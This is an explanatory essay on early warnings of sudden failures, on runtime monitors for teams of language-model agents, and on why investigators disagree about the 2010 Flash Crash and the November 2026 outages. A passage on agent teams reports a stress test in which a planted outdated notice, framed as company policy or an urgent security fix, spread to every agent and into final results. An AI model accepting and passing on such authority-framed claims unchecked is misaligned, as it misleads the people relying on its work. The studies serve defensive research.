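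When the warnings appeared, these populations were still likely to recover and their conditions had not changed, so their later collapse does not make the warnings correct. The fallacy in the title is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is innocent with the chance that the suspect is innocent given the evidence. A researcher who looks only at market crashes or cloud outages makes the same mistake if she finds rising variance before most of them and concludes that rising variance predicts them. She also has to count how often variance rose and no crash or outage followed.

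### Signals in the wrong place

A warning may also appear in one part of a system but not in the part an operator is watching. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, simulated a slow upstream system that affects a faster downstream one, each with its own threshold. They estimated the recovery rate, extrapolated its trend and predicted a collapse if the trend came close enough to zero. This worked for the upstream system over short periods, but the predictions quickly got worse further ahead.

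Predictions about the downstream system kept some of their skill if it responded in proportion to the upstream system throughout. If the upstream system affected it only while collapsing, predictions made beforehand were no better than chance, because the downstream system had been stable until then and its fluctuations contained no information about what was coming. A false alarm is also possible if conditions worsen but then improve before reaching the threshold, because until they improve, the trend looks the same as one that reaches it.

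Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied measurements that mix the part of a system that is losing stability with parts that are not. The measured variance is then the sum of a part that grows as 1/√*r* and a constant background. Suppose these start at 1 and 10, and an operator notices a 50% increase. The variance of the weakening part alone rises that much after 56% of the distance to the threshold, but the variance of the mixture does so only after 98%. The signal vanishes entirely, as the paper's title suggests, only if the measurement misses the weakening part, but it may otherwise come too late to be useful. The same could happen to a robotaxi company that monitors the average delay across a city while one district is close to gridlock.

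### A test on honey bees

Honey bee colonies can collapse suddenly, and some researchers have proposed monitoring them by hive temperature. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five, which survived.

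The researchers rated each signal by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen collapsing case a more alarming score than a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rising variance** | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| **Rising autocorrelation** | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| **Falling mean temperature** | 0.57 | 0.66 |

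Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in hives that survived. Mean temperature did slightly better. With only five hives in each group, chance could easily produce any of these results, so the study doesn't show that mean temperature works or that the other signals can't.

The simulations in the same paper help explain the lack of success. Proverbio and colleagues used a model of a colony that does show critical slowing down. With one year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling rate. With much longer records, the signals became significant after about 1,600 days, by which time a real colony would have gone through four winters. In the real hives, temperature also followed the colony's strength only loosely, and its random fluctuations were strongly correlated over time, which the simple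 model does not allow for.

### Which multi-agent failures drift slowly?

Critical slowing down can give a useful warning only if a system approaches a threshold gradually and recovers from small disturbances much faster than it nears the threshold. Boettiger and colleagues list several kinds of sudden change that do not meet this condition, including large outside shocks and chance jumps between two stable states. In some models, variance even falls before a collapse. Slowing down can also occur in a system that then changes smoothly and never collapses.

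The San Francisco power cut was an external shock, so nothing in the behaviour of Waymo's cars the day before could have revealed that a substation would catch fire. The queue for remote help may have recovered more and more slowly from small surges in the five hours between when the first traffic signals went dark and when the queue overflowed. But if a surge took ten minutes to fade, measuring the recovery rate to within 20% would have taken over eight hours. Comparing the number of requests with the number the staff could answer would have been easier.

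The overloaded database poses a different problem, because its recovery time barely changes as it becomes vulnerable. It can answer 300 queries a second, and retries can keep it in a failed state at any load above 150. Suppose its load grows slowly over several months. It clears a backlog of 100 queries in 0.63 seconds when the load is 140 queries a second, and in 0.71 seconds when the load is 160. The difference is small because the normal state is still stable, and only a second, failed state has become possible. The slowdown is obvious at 280, when the same backlog takes five seconds to clear, but for months before that, a ten-second freeze could have caused a lasting failure. Once the freeze happens, the retry loop is far too fast for anyone to collect statistics.

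Groups of agents that follow one another's opinions are a better fit. In the formula of De Marzo and colleagues, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures how much they lean towards the first opinion on their own. Suppose β = 2 and the group holds the second opinion. If each agent updates once per round on average, the group recovers from a small disturbance at a rate of *k* = 1 − β(1 − *m*²) per round, where *m* is the first opinion's lead. As *h* rises, *k* falls from 0.83 at *h* = 0 to 0.53 at *h* = 0.2 and 0.18 at *h* = 0.26. When *h* reaches about 0.27, *k* is zero and the whole group switches to the first opinion.

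If *h* rose slowly, perhaps because the agents kept reading documents that favoured the first opinion, the group's votes would fluctuate more widely and for longer before the switch. This result comes from the formula rather than an experiment, and a group of 50 agents might switch earlier by chance. The result also assumes that β and *h* change gradually. A company that replaces the underlying model overnight changes both at once, so the group may cross the threshold without approaching it gradually.

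## Can a team of AI agents be caught going wrong while it runs?

A team of language-model agents often finishes a task in ten or twenty messages, too few to reveal a slow drift towards a threshold. But the messages are in plain language, so another model can monitor the run by reading each one as it appears. After every message, the monitor must choose between "continue" and "alarm". This is harder than tracing a failure after the run has ended, because the monitor cannot use later messages or the outcome to tell whether an odd step was a mistake or a detour.

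An early alarm could save a lot of computation. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and Wu (2026) monitored a team of three agents for signs of trouble such as loops and unstable tools. In failed runs that triggered a warning, the team used on average 58.1% of its tokens (the units of text a model processes) after the first warning.

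### Finding the decisive error

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a monitor to find the *decisive error*, the earliest step at which a correction would have let the team succeed. In one run, the team had to find a hotel's location. The decisive error came when a search agent returned the hotel's name instead, which a manager agent then repeated as the final answer. Taken literally, the formal definition could also pick a harmless early step, because a different first move might have led to success by another route, but in practice the researchers required each labelled step to contain an actual mistake.

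The researchers collected 2,272 runs, of which 1,114 failed. In each run, a small team of agents worked on a maths problem, wrote code or answered a question by searching the web. Runs averaged 11.5 turns. To get failures with a known cause, the researchers took successful runs, rewrote one turn to include a mistake, and kept the runs that then failed. All 247 coding failures and 333 of the 397 maths failures came from this procedure. For runs that failed naturally, the language model GPT-5.4 proposed candidates for the decisive error, and at least two of three further checks had to confirm the choice.

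The monitor is a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first stage of training used two copies of each failed run, one cut off just before the decisive error and one just after it. The model learned to let the run continue in the first case and raise an alarm in the second. The second stage rewarded it for naming the right agent and a step close to the right one, and penalized it for false alarms and missed errors. The researchers then tested it on 163 failed and 169 successful runs.

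| Monitor | Failed runs in which it named the decisive step | Alarms before that step | Alarms at that step | Alarms after that step | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentForesight** | 59.5% | 2.4% | 40.0% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 54.0% | 30.3% | 47.9% | 21.8% | 43.2% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 38.0% | 50.7% | 38.9% | 10.4% | 85.8% |

The three middle columns are shares of each monitor's alarms in failed runs. AgentForesight raised 125 such alarms, 50 of them at the decisive step and 44 one turn later. It mostly detects errors after they happen, though usually before the run ends.

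The false-alarm rate is impressively low, but it would probably be higher in ordinary use. The researchers discarded any successful run with a tool error or a turn that strayed from the goal, whereas real teams often make mistakes and recover. Three of the four false alarms came in maths runs where a verifier agent got a wrong result and then corrected itself. Failures also made up half of the test runs. If only 1% of runs failed, 10,000 runs would produce about 77 correct alarms and 234 false ones at the same rates.

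Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The monitor's combined score for finding the exact step without false alarms was 77 out of 100 in maths and 79 in coding, but only 49 on the web tasks, where most failures were natural. On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.7% for their monitor and 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't both be based on the same number of runs from that collection, but they match 15 out of 26 and 16 out of 42. If those are the counts, each monitor was scored only on the runs in which it raised an alarm, and the two found about the same number of errors.

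Zhang and colleagues advise operators not to treat the verdicts as "hard kill switches". They recommend showing the monitor's confidence and, where safety is critical, adding graded responses or a human decision.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Other monitors estimate the chance that a run will fail, without identifying the step that went wrong. *Dream2Discern* (2026), a later monitor from the AgentForesight group, does this by learning from artificially difficult variants of existing runs. Researchers usually rate such monitors by AUC, the measure used in the honey bee study, and report values between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a monitor can score this well without using any data from the run.

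Suppose an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first task nine times and the second once. A monitor that always gives the first task a 10% chance of failure and the second 90% has an AUC of 0.90 over the twenty runs. But it gives every attempt at the same task the same score, so it cannot distinguish failed attempts from successful ones within a task, and its AUC there is 0.5. In the data these researchers studied, over 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUC were between runs of different tasks or by different models.

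Among runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Reading the model's internal states did not help much. In one set of coding runs the score rose to 0.65 after twenty turns, but in another it stayed at chance. Stopping bad runs early would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget only if the score reached an estimated 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks are hard still helps in deciding which to attempt. This objection does not apply to AgentForesight's ability to name the decisive step, because knowing that a task is hard does not reveal where a run went wrong.

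Failures are hard to catch midway partly because agents change course. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked agents doing web research to state their confidence at every step. Halfway through a run, neither this confidence nor any other measure of uncertainty predicted failure with an average AUC above 0.60, but confidence at the last step reached 0.85. On one benchmark, agents abandoned a line of search in 87% of runs, so early doubts often had no bearing on the final answer. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence produced more correct answers than interrupting runs midway, for a similar number of steps. Confidence was more informative in coding tasks, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through, perhaps because an agent cannot abandon a path so easily once it has changed a file. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) likewise found that only a few turns bear strongly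 on a failure and that they tend to come late.

### How one false statement spreads

A monitor that reads a whole run may catch a mistake only after other agents have adopted it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a single false statement spreads through a team. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* relies on the statement. In each round, an agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ, and passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β. The new value of *s*ᵢ is then

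(1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − β*s*ⱼ)],

where the product Π runs over the agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already relied on the statement and keeps it, and the second is the chance that it newly adopts it.

While few agents rely on the statement, it spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its links feed back into one another. ρ is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. The ratio βρ/δ plays the same role as the propagation rate λ, since an agent relies on the statement for 1/δ rounds on average.

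The criterion can mislead in small teams. If each agent in a chain reads only the one before it, there is no feedback, so ρ is zero and the criterion predicts no amplification. The statement can still pass down the chain until every agent accepts it, which takes only four steps in a team of five. Xie and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic and do not offer it as a calibrated prediction.

The experiments tested six common frameworks for building agent teams by placing an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains. In hub-and-worker teams it reached all the workers once the hub accepted it, and in teams where all agents read each other's messages it reached everyone within about three steps. Every agent ended up relying on it in five of the six frameworks, some of which included reviewers. The spread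 also depended on where an error started. In one framework, a false statement that started at the hub always spread to the whole team, but the infection rate was only 9.7% when it started with a worker. In another framework, the rates were 100% and 15.9%.

The wording of a false claim also affected how often it reached the team's final result. A plain claim in an ordinary message rarely did. When the researchers presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

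Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents and splits every message into individual claims. It passes on claims that agree with what it has already confirmed and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the evidence. Depending on the setting, it labels uncertain claims or checks them. Across three frameworks, the false statement stayed out of the final result in 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens and took 218 seconds for each successful run, against 13,000 tokens and 92 seconds for self-review. It also used a knowledge base that the researchers built, which may have made checking easier than it would be in practice.

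Detection alone did almost nothing. When the program could check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Blocking can also be too strict. Two rival tools kept the statement out in more than three quarters of runs, but at most 16% of their runs produced a clean, usable result.

### Accurate warnings that make things worse

A monitor can do harm if agents respond badly to its interruptions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a single agent's run would fail, and its predictions had an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to reconsider. They then compared runs of the same tasks with and without these interventions.

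Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without the monitor. Its interventions rescue a failing run with probability *r* and ruin a sound one with probability *d*. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, *p* was 89%, *r* was about 12% and *d* was about 56%. Intervention should help here because *p* is above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Out of 1,000 runs, it would rescue 107 of the 890 failures and ruin 62 of the 110 successes, for a net gain of 45. If only 600 of the 1,000 runs would have failed, the same rates would rescue 72 and ruin 224, for a net loss of 152. The full ALFWorld test also showed a gain, from 5.8% to 8.6% with added warnings. But the estimate of *d* is rough. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 9 ruined runs out of only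 16 successes, so the true rate could easily be a third or three quarters.

On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, the language model MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly by itself and 38% with interventions from a monitor. The interventions must have ruined at least 26 of every 64 runs that would have succeeded, or 41%, even if they rescued none. The share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In a similar case with another model, the agent immediately identified which *Roseanne* actor appears in *Scream 2*, but the monitor interrupted, the agent began a search, the monitor interrupted again, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. All the ruined runs that were analysed had been correct within the first two steps.

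The other two models lost between zero and about seven points on the same questions, depending on the type of intervention. These results do not fit the paper's own counts for MiniMax on two benchmarks, 61 rescued runs and 62 ruined ones, which would mean almost no net change. The collapse is not in doubt, because it appeared in every repetition.

The monitor's accuracy is less certain. Vasudev and colleagues measured its AUC across 21 tasks, so it may have detected hard tasks rather than failing runs, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues would suspect. But Vasudev and colleagues also calculated that even if the system intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by just 4 to 8 points, because most failing runs still failed after an interruption. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points.

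The rule gives a much more favourable answer for AgentForesight. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had the agent redo the step AgentForesight had named, using the monitor's explanation. This rescued 107 of the 163 failed runs, so *r* was 66%. They did not try this on successful runs, but if the system acted only on alarms, *d* could not exceed the false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Intervention would then help whenever more than about 3.5% of runs would fail without it. However, redoing a step that contains a planted mistake removes the mistake, and the successful runs were unusually clean. If *r* were half as large and *d* ten times as large, the threshold would be 42%.

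### Where real-time detection matters most

The rule gives equal weight to rescuing a run and ruining one. If an undetected failure is *L* times as bad as a ruined run, the threshold becomes *d*/(*Lr* + *d*). With the ALFWorld rates and *L* = 100, the threshold falls from 82% to 4.5%. A monitor that ruins many runs may therefore be worthwhile for an agent that handles medical decisions but not for one that answers trivia questions.

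Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives three reasons to monitor an agent closely: the stakes are high, its actions are hard to undo (such as deleting records or transferring money), or it has wide freedom (for instance to choose its own tools or keep a memory between sessions). The organisation, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, since no single check catches everything. It also warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people who have to respond.

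An action that can't be undone has to be checked before it is taken. More than half of AgentForesight's alarms in failed runs came after the decisive step, when agents could still redo a calculation but couldn't take back an email they had sent.

### Agents with different owners

None of these tests involved a large, open population of agents with different owners. AgentForesight monitored small teams whose agents all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Xie and colleagues used teams with a fixed network and a program that could read and block every message. Esfandyaridoulabi and Vasudev each studied failure prediction in agents working alone.

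In an open population, agents come and go, and each company sees only its own agents' messages. A monitor that detects a false statement may be unable to make another company's agent withdraw it. The agents may not share a task, in which case there is no final result for defining failure or training a monitor. Even complete access would not solve the problem if no single step is wrong. In the naming game, the groups became biased even though every choice an agent made was legitimate, so a monitor looking for a decisive error would have found none.

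## Why do investigators disagree about what caused a failure?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes, without any news to explain it, and recovered within the next fifteen minutes. Investigators still disagree about what caused this "Flash Crash", even though they knew how it ended, had detailed trading records and could take years to study them, advantages that no monitor has during a run.

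### The Flash Crash

The fall centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades in Chicago. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from a joint staff report published in September 2010 by two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in a nervous market with few buyers, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Traders who buy and resell within seconds bought some of the contracts and then began passing them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

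By 2:45:28, buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds and E-mini prices steadied, but the prices of individual shares kept swinging for several minutes. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

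Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, told the Senate two weeks later that its markets had "functioned properly". His testimony put the day's total volume at 5.7 million E-minis. The big sale was only 1.3% of that, which makes it look harmless. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a twelfth of the sale.

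### Five accounts of one crash

Readers can easily take the joint report as blaming the seller, later identified as Waddell & Reed. But Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that it showed "no one culprit", because bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the market all day and buyers were already scarce.

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records of over 15,000 accounts to study the fast traders, which they identified as the 16 busiest accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in a draft that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version makes more cautious claims about causes and reports that the relation between the traders' holdings and prices did not change significantly as the market fell. The two findings are compatible, because reselling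 within seconds can be harmless on a quiet day but push prices down when everyone is selling. But the fall lasted less than 14 minutes, so the statistical test could have missed a change in the last few seconds, when the fast traders hurriedly sold about 2,000 contracts.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) found in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that order flow was abnormally toxic well before the crash. They call order flow *toxic* when the people who supply quotes keep losing to better-informed traders and so have reason to withdraw. Their measure divides trading into blocks of equal volume and averages the imbalance between buying and selling. For example, a block with 70 purchases and 30 sales counts as 0.4. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) objected in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that the measure peaked after the crash rather than before it, and mainly tracked trading volume.

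Menkveld and Yueshen blame the crash on broken links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices in line by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. Just before the crash, prices diverged across trading venues, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash, according to their summary for INSEAD Knowledge. A large seller in Chicago could then reach only the buyers in Chicago. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence as "suggestive", which seems right, since a rush of selling could have caused both the divergence and the crash.

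In 2015, American prosecutors and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with *spoofing*, placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best price and moved them whenever the market came near. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the market. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

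His admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, but he could not know whether the market would have crashed without him. Prosecutors did not have to show that he caused the crash, because neither of the charges he admitted requires one. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* lists them as one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues think the crash would probably have happened anyway. They found little or no relation between orders that far from the best price and later price movements, and Sarao had cancelled his orders by 2:40, about two minutes before the abrupt fall began. They acknowledge that they cannot exclude an indirect effect, if some trading programs watched those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

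Some of the disagreement arises because investigators had different data. Kirilenko and colleagues had records only of completed trades, so they could see almost none of Sarao's spoofing, because his layering program led to trades in just 81 contracts that day. Aldrich and colleagues had the full list of waiting orders but not the traders' identities. Menkveld and Yueshen had the large seller's own records. The accounts are also not fully independent, because the joint report drew on an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues.

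The investigators were also partly answering different questions. A sale can start a crash, other traders' reactions can amplify it, and a shortage of buyers can make the market vulnerable, while a court may care only about who broke the law. These answers can all be true. Each factor was present on other days without a crash, so none was enough by itself.

| Role | Candidate | When it was present without a crash |
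|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The sale of 75,000 contracts | The same firm had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, spreading 75,000 contracts over more than five hours |
| **Amplifier** | Fast traders reselling within seconds | They traded in much the same way on the three previous days |
| **Precondition** | A strained market | On 9 August 2011, prices followed a similar path for most of the same hour, with even heavier message traffic |
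| **Culpable act** | Sarao's spoofing | He manipulated prices on at least eleven other days |

### When removing one cause changes nothing

Lawyers and engineers often use the *but-for test*, under which an action caused an event if the event would not have happened without the action. The test fails when there are more causes than necessary. Suppose three funds, A, B and C, each sell the same amount, and any two of the sales are enough to crash the market. Without A's sale, the other two would still crash it. The same is true if only B's or only C's sale is removed, so by this test none of the funds caused the crash.

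Halpern and Pearl (2005) repaired the test in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe an event with variables and equations. Here, *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the fund sold and 0 if it did not, and the market crashes if *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2. For an action to be a cause, both it and the event must have occurred, and we must be able to change some of the other variables so that the event depends on the action. To keep these changes from creating false causes, the event must still occur when the action does, even if we undo some of the changes or hold other variables at their real values. A cause also may not include unnecessary parts.

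To test whether fund A's sale was a cause, we suppose that B had not sold. A and C together would still crash the market, but C alone would not, so A's sale is a cause. By symmetry, B's and C's sales are also causes.

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern turned this into a score. If *k* is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the event depends on the action, the action's degree of responsibility is

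1/(*k* + 1).

Each of the three funds has a *k* of 1, so each scores 1/2. If all three sales had been necessary, each fund would score 1, and if any one had been enough, each would score 1/3. The scores are not shares of the damage, since in the original example they add up to 1.5.

The scores depend on how the analyst models the event. Suppose B and C run the same trading program, and the analyst treats them as one agent that either sells or does not. That agent's sale is then both necessary and sufficient for the crash, so its score is 1 and A's drops from 1/2 to 0, although nothing about the market has changed. Anyone who scores the Flash Crash likewise has to decide whether to treat the 16 fast traders as one agent or 16.

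The order of events can matter as well. Suppose either of two funds could crash the market alone, but A's order arrives first and uses up all the buyers. Both funds are causes if the model records only whether each sold, but only A is if the model also records whose order used up the buyers. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revised the definition so that analysts can hold other variables only at their real values. Under this definition, no single sale in the case of the three funds is a cause, but any two together are.

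The hardest part is writing the equations. An analyst of the Flash Crash would have to know what each trading program would have done if the big sale had never happened. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers do not have the programs' specifications and cannot rerun the day. Two investigators can use the formal method to find exactly which assumptions they disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

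Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it believed before acting. If a fund thought there was a 1% chance that the market was this fragile, and that otherwise its sale would do no harm, its blame is 1% of 1/2, or 0.005. Aldrich and colleagues similarly argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

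### Knowing how it ended

It is difficult to judge what people could have foreseen once the outcome is known. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Each of the other groups also read that one of these outcomes had occurred.

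| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after reading that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **British victory** | 34% | 57% |
| **Gurkha victory** | 21% | 38% |
| **Stalemate without a peace settlement** | 32% | 48% |
| **Stalemate with a peace settlement** | 12% | 27% |

At most one of these outcomes can be true, so the students were not responding to clues in the account about the real ending. They also judged facts to be more relevant if they fitted the outcome they had been told. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

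An investigator faces the same problem when deciding which facts to report. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* says that about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m. on the day of the crash, and that the regulators' preliminary report drew attention to one that had only sold. A fund that only sold for twenty minutes would have attracted little notice if prices had held. One partial remedy is to look for similar days that ended well, as Aldrich and colleagues did with August 2011.

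### Where the search stops

A *root cause* is supposed to be where an explanation begins, but one can nearly always ask what caused it. The E-mini fell because buyers disappeared. They disappeared partly because a program was selling without regard to price. The firm used that program to protect its shares against a fall, which it feared partly because of the news from Europe.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, wrote in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) that investigators stop tracing causes when they run out of information, reach something abnormal that is familiar as an explanation, or find something they know how to fix. Interests also play a part, as when the grid operator and the power companies blamed each other for the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Where an investigation stops affects which remedy it suggests. For the Flash Crash,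 stopping at the selling program suggests limits on such programs, stopping at the broken links between markets suggests coordinating their rules, and stopping at Sarao suggests a prosecution.

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, called attributing an accident to a root cause "fundamentally wrong" in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that accidents in well-defended systems require several small failures, which are each necessary but only sufficient together. In his view, people name a single cause because they need somewhere specific to put the blame.

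The table of candidates for the Flash Crash supports Cook's point that no single factor was sufficient. His claim that each factor is necessary has less support, since none of the three funds' sales was necessary. His objection to naming a root cause also does not apply to every large failure. If a whole fleet of cars stops because its software cannot recognise a dark traffic signal, that fault is the root cause, and correcting it solves the problem.

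### Asking why the controls did not work

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents without choosing a root cause. Like STPA, her method for finding hazards in advance, it models a system as layers of controllers. According to the *CAST Handbook* (2019), investigators first establish the losses, the hazard and the events, without attributing blame. They then draw the control structure that should have prevented the loss. For every controller, they ask what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed right at the time, given its information and goals. They then look for weaknesses that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, and finally recommend changes.

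Asking why an action seemed right is meant to counter hindsight, but it is also useful when the controller is a program. In the Flash Crash, the selling program received feedback about volume but ignored price. It was designed as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers, although much of the trading was fast traders passing the same contracts around.

This mistake creates a loop. Suppose other people's ordinary business produces *V*₀ trades a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to *h* further trades as others resell it. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so the total volume settles at

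*V* = *V*₀/[1 − 0.09(1 + *h*)].

With *h* = 2, volume settles 37% above *V*₀, and the program sells 37% faster than its designers might have expected. With *h* = 5, volume more than doubles. With *h* above about 10, volume grows without limit. The term 0.09(1 + *h*) is the number of trades that each trade causes in the next minute, so it works like the propagation rate λ. The real value of *h* is unknown and must have varied, but a cap on sales per minute would break the loop at any value of *h*.

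An investigator using CAST would also examine the other controllers. Nobody trading E-minis had a duty to keep offering to buy. The exchange could pause its own contract but not the shares trading elsewhere. Sarao spoofed the market from at least January 2009 to April 2014, so the investigator would ask why supervisors took so long to stop him, as well as whether he caused one crash.

The method does not rank the weaknesses it finds, so a company may receive dozens of recommendations without knowing which would have mattered most. Investigators still have to decide how far up the control structure to go, which is another form of the stopping problem. The method also describes the whole system, which is not enough for a court that must decide whether one person is liable.

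### The outages of November 2026

Investigators of the Flash Crash were at least sure that they were explaining one event, but in November 2026 people disagreed about whether several system failures were a single event. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists seven organisations whose systems failed between the 11th and the 17th.

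| Date | Organisation | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| **11 November** | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| **13 November** | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours |
| **16 November** | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| **16 November** | United Airlines | A system outage |
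| **17 November** | Apple | An internal update |
| **17 November** | Marriott | A technical issue |
| **17 November** | National Security Agency | Routine maintenance |

Many people suspected that the outages had a common cause, perhaps an attack or AI. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link or of an attack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The Associated Press learned of a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected it with the outages.

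Coincidence is a reasonable explanation only if such outages are common. If they happen independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has seven or more is about 0.4%. At two a week it is 21%, and at three a week 83%. The rate depends on which outages people count. Once outages are in the news, reporters include smaller ones, and trouble signing in to a hotel chain's website might not have made a national list in a quieter month.

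Officials found no evidence of a common trigger, but the outages could still share a precondition. AI tools have been finding many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to install the fixes, which sometimes break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on fixes for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The agency itself cited routine maintenance. Both explanations may be true, if the systems failed during maintenance and the fixes then stopped them from restarting. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report no such connection for the other six outages, and Microsoft's faulty fix dates from the summer, before the PHP alert in October. Investigators could test whether urgent fixes contributed by comparing failure rates in organisations that had just installed them with those in similar organisations that had not.

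In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, a Fortune commentary, Goldstein (2026) finds the outages more frightening because they were not attacks. This view has some merit, because a defender can look for an attacker and shut them out, but a shared habit of hurried patching would keep causing unrelated failures.

### Acting on an incomplete explanation

People can prevent a failure from recurring without settling every disagreement about its cause. Engineers who find the loop that sustains a metastable failure can break it even if they never learn what started the failure. Similarly, after the Flash Crash, a firm could have capped its program's sales per minute before anyone decided whether Sarao had contributed. It would only have needed to know that the program reacted to trading volume and that reselling inflated that volume.

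Later crashes also suggest that removing one trigger is not enough. Menkveld and Yueshen mention another flash crash in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press' Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and several in 2019, when Sarao was already banned from trading. A remedy that works under several of the rival explanations is therefore better than one that works only if a particular explanation is correct.

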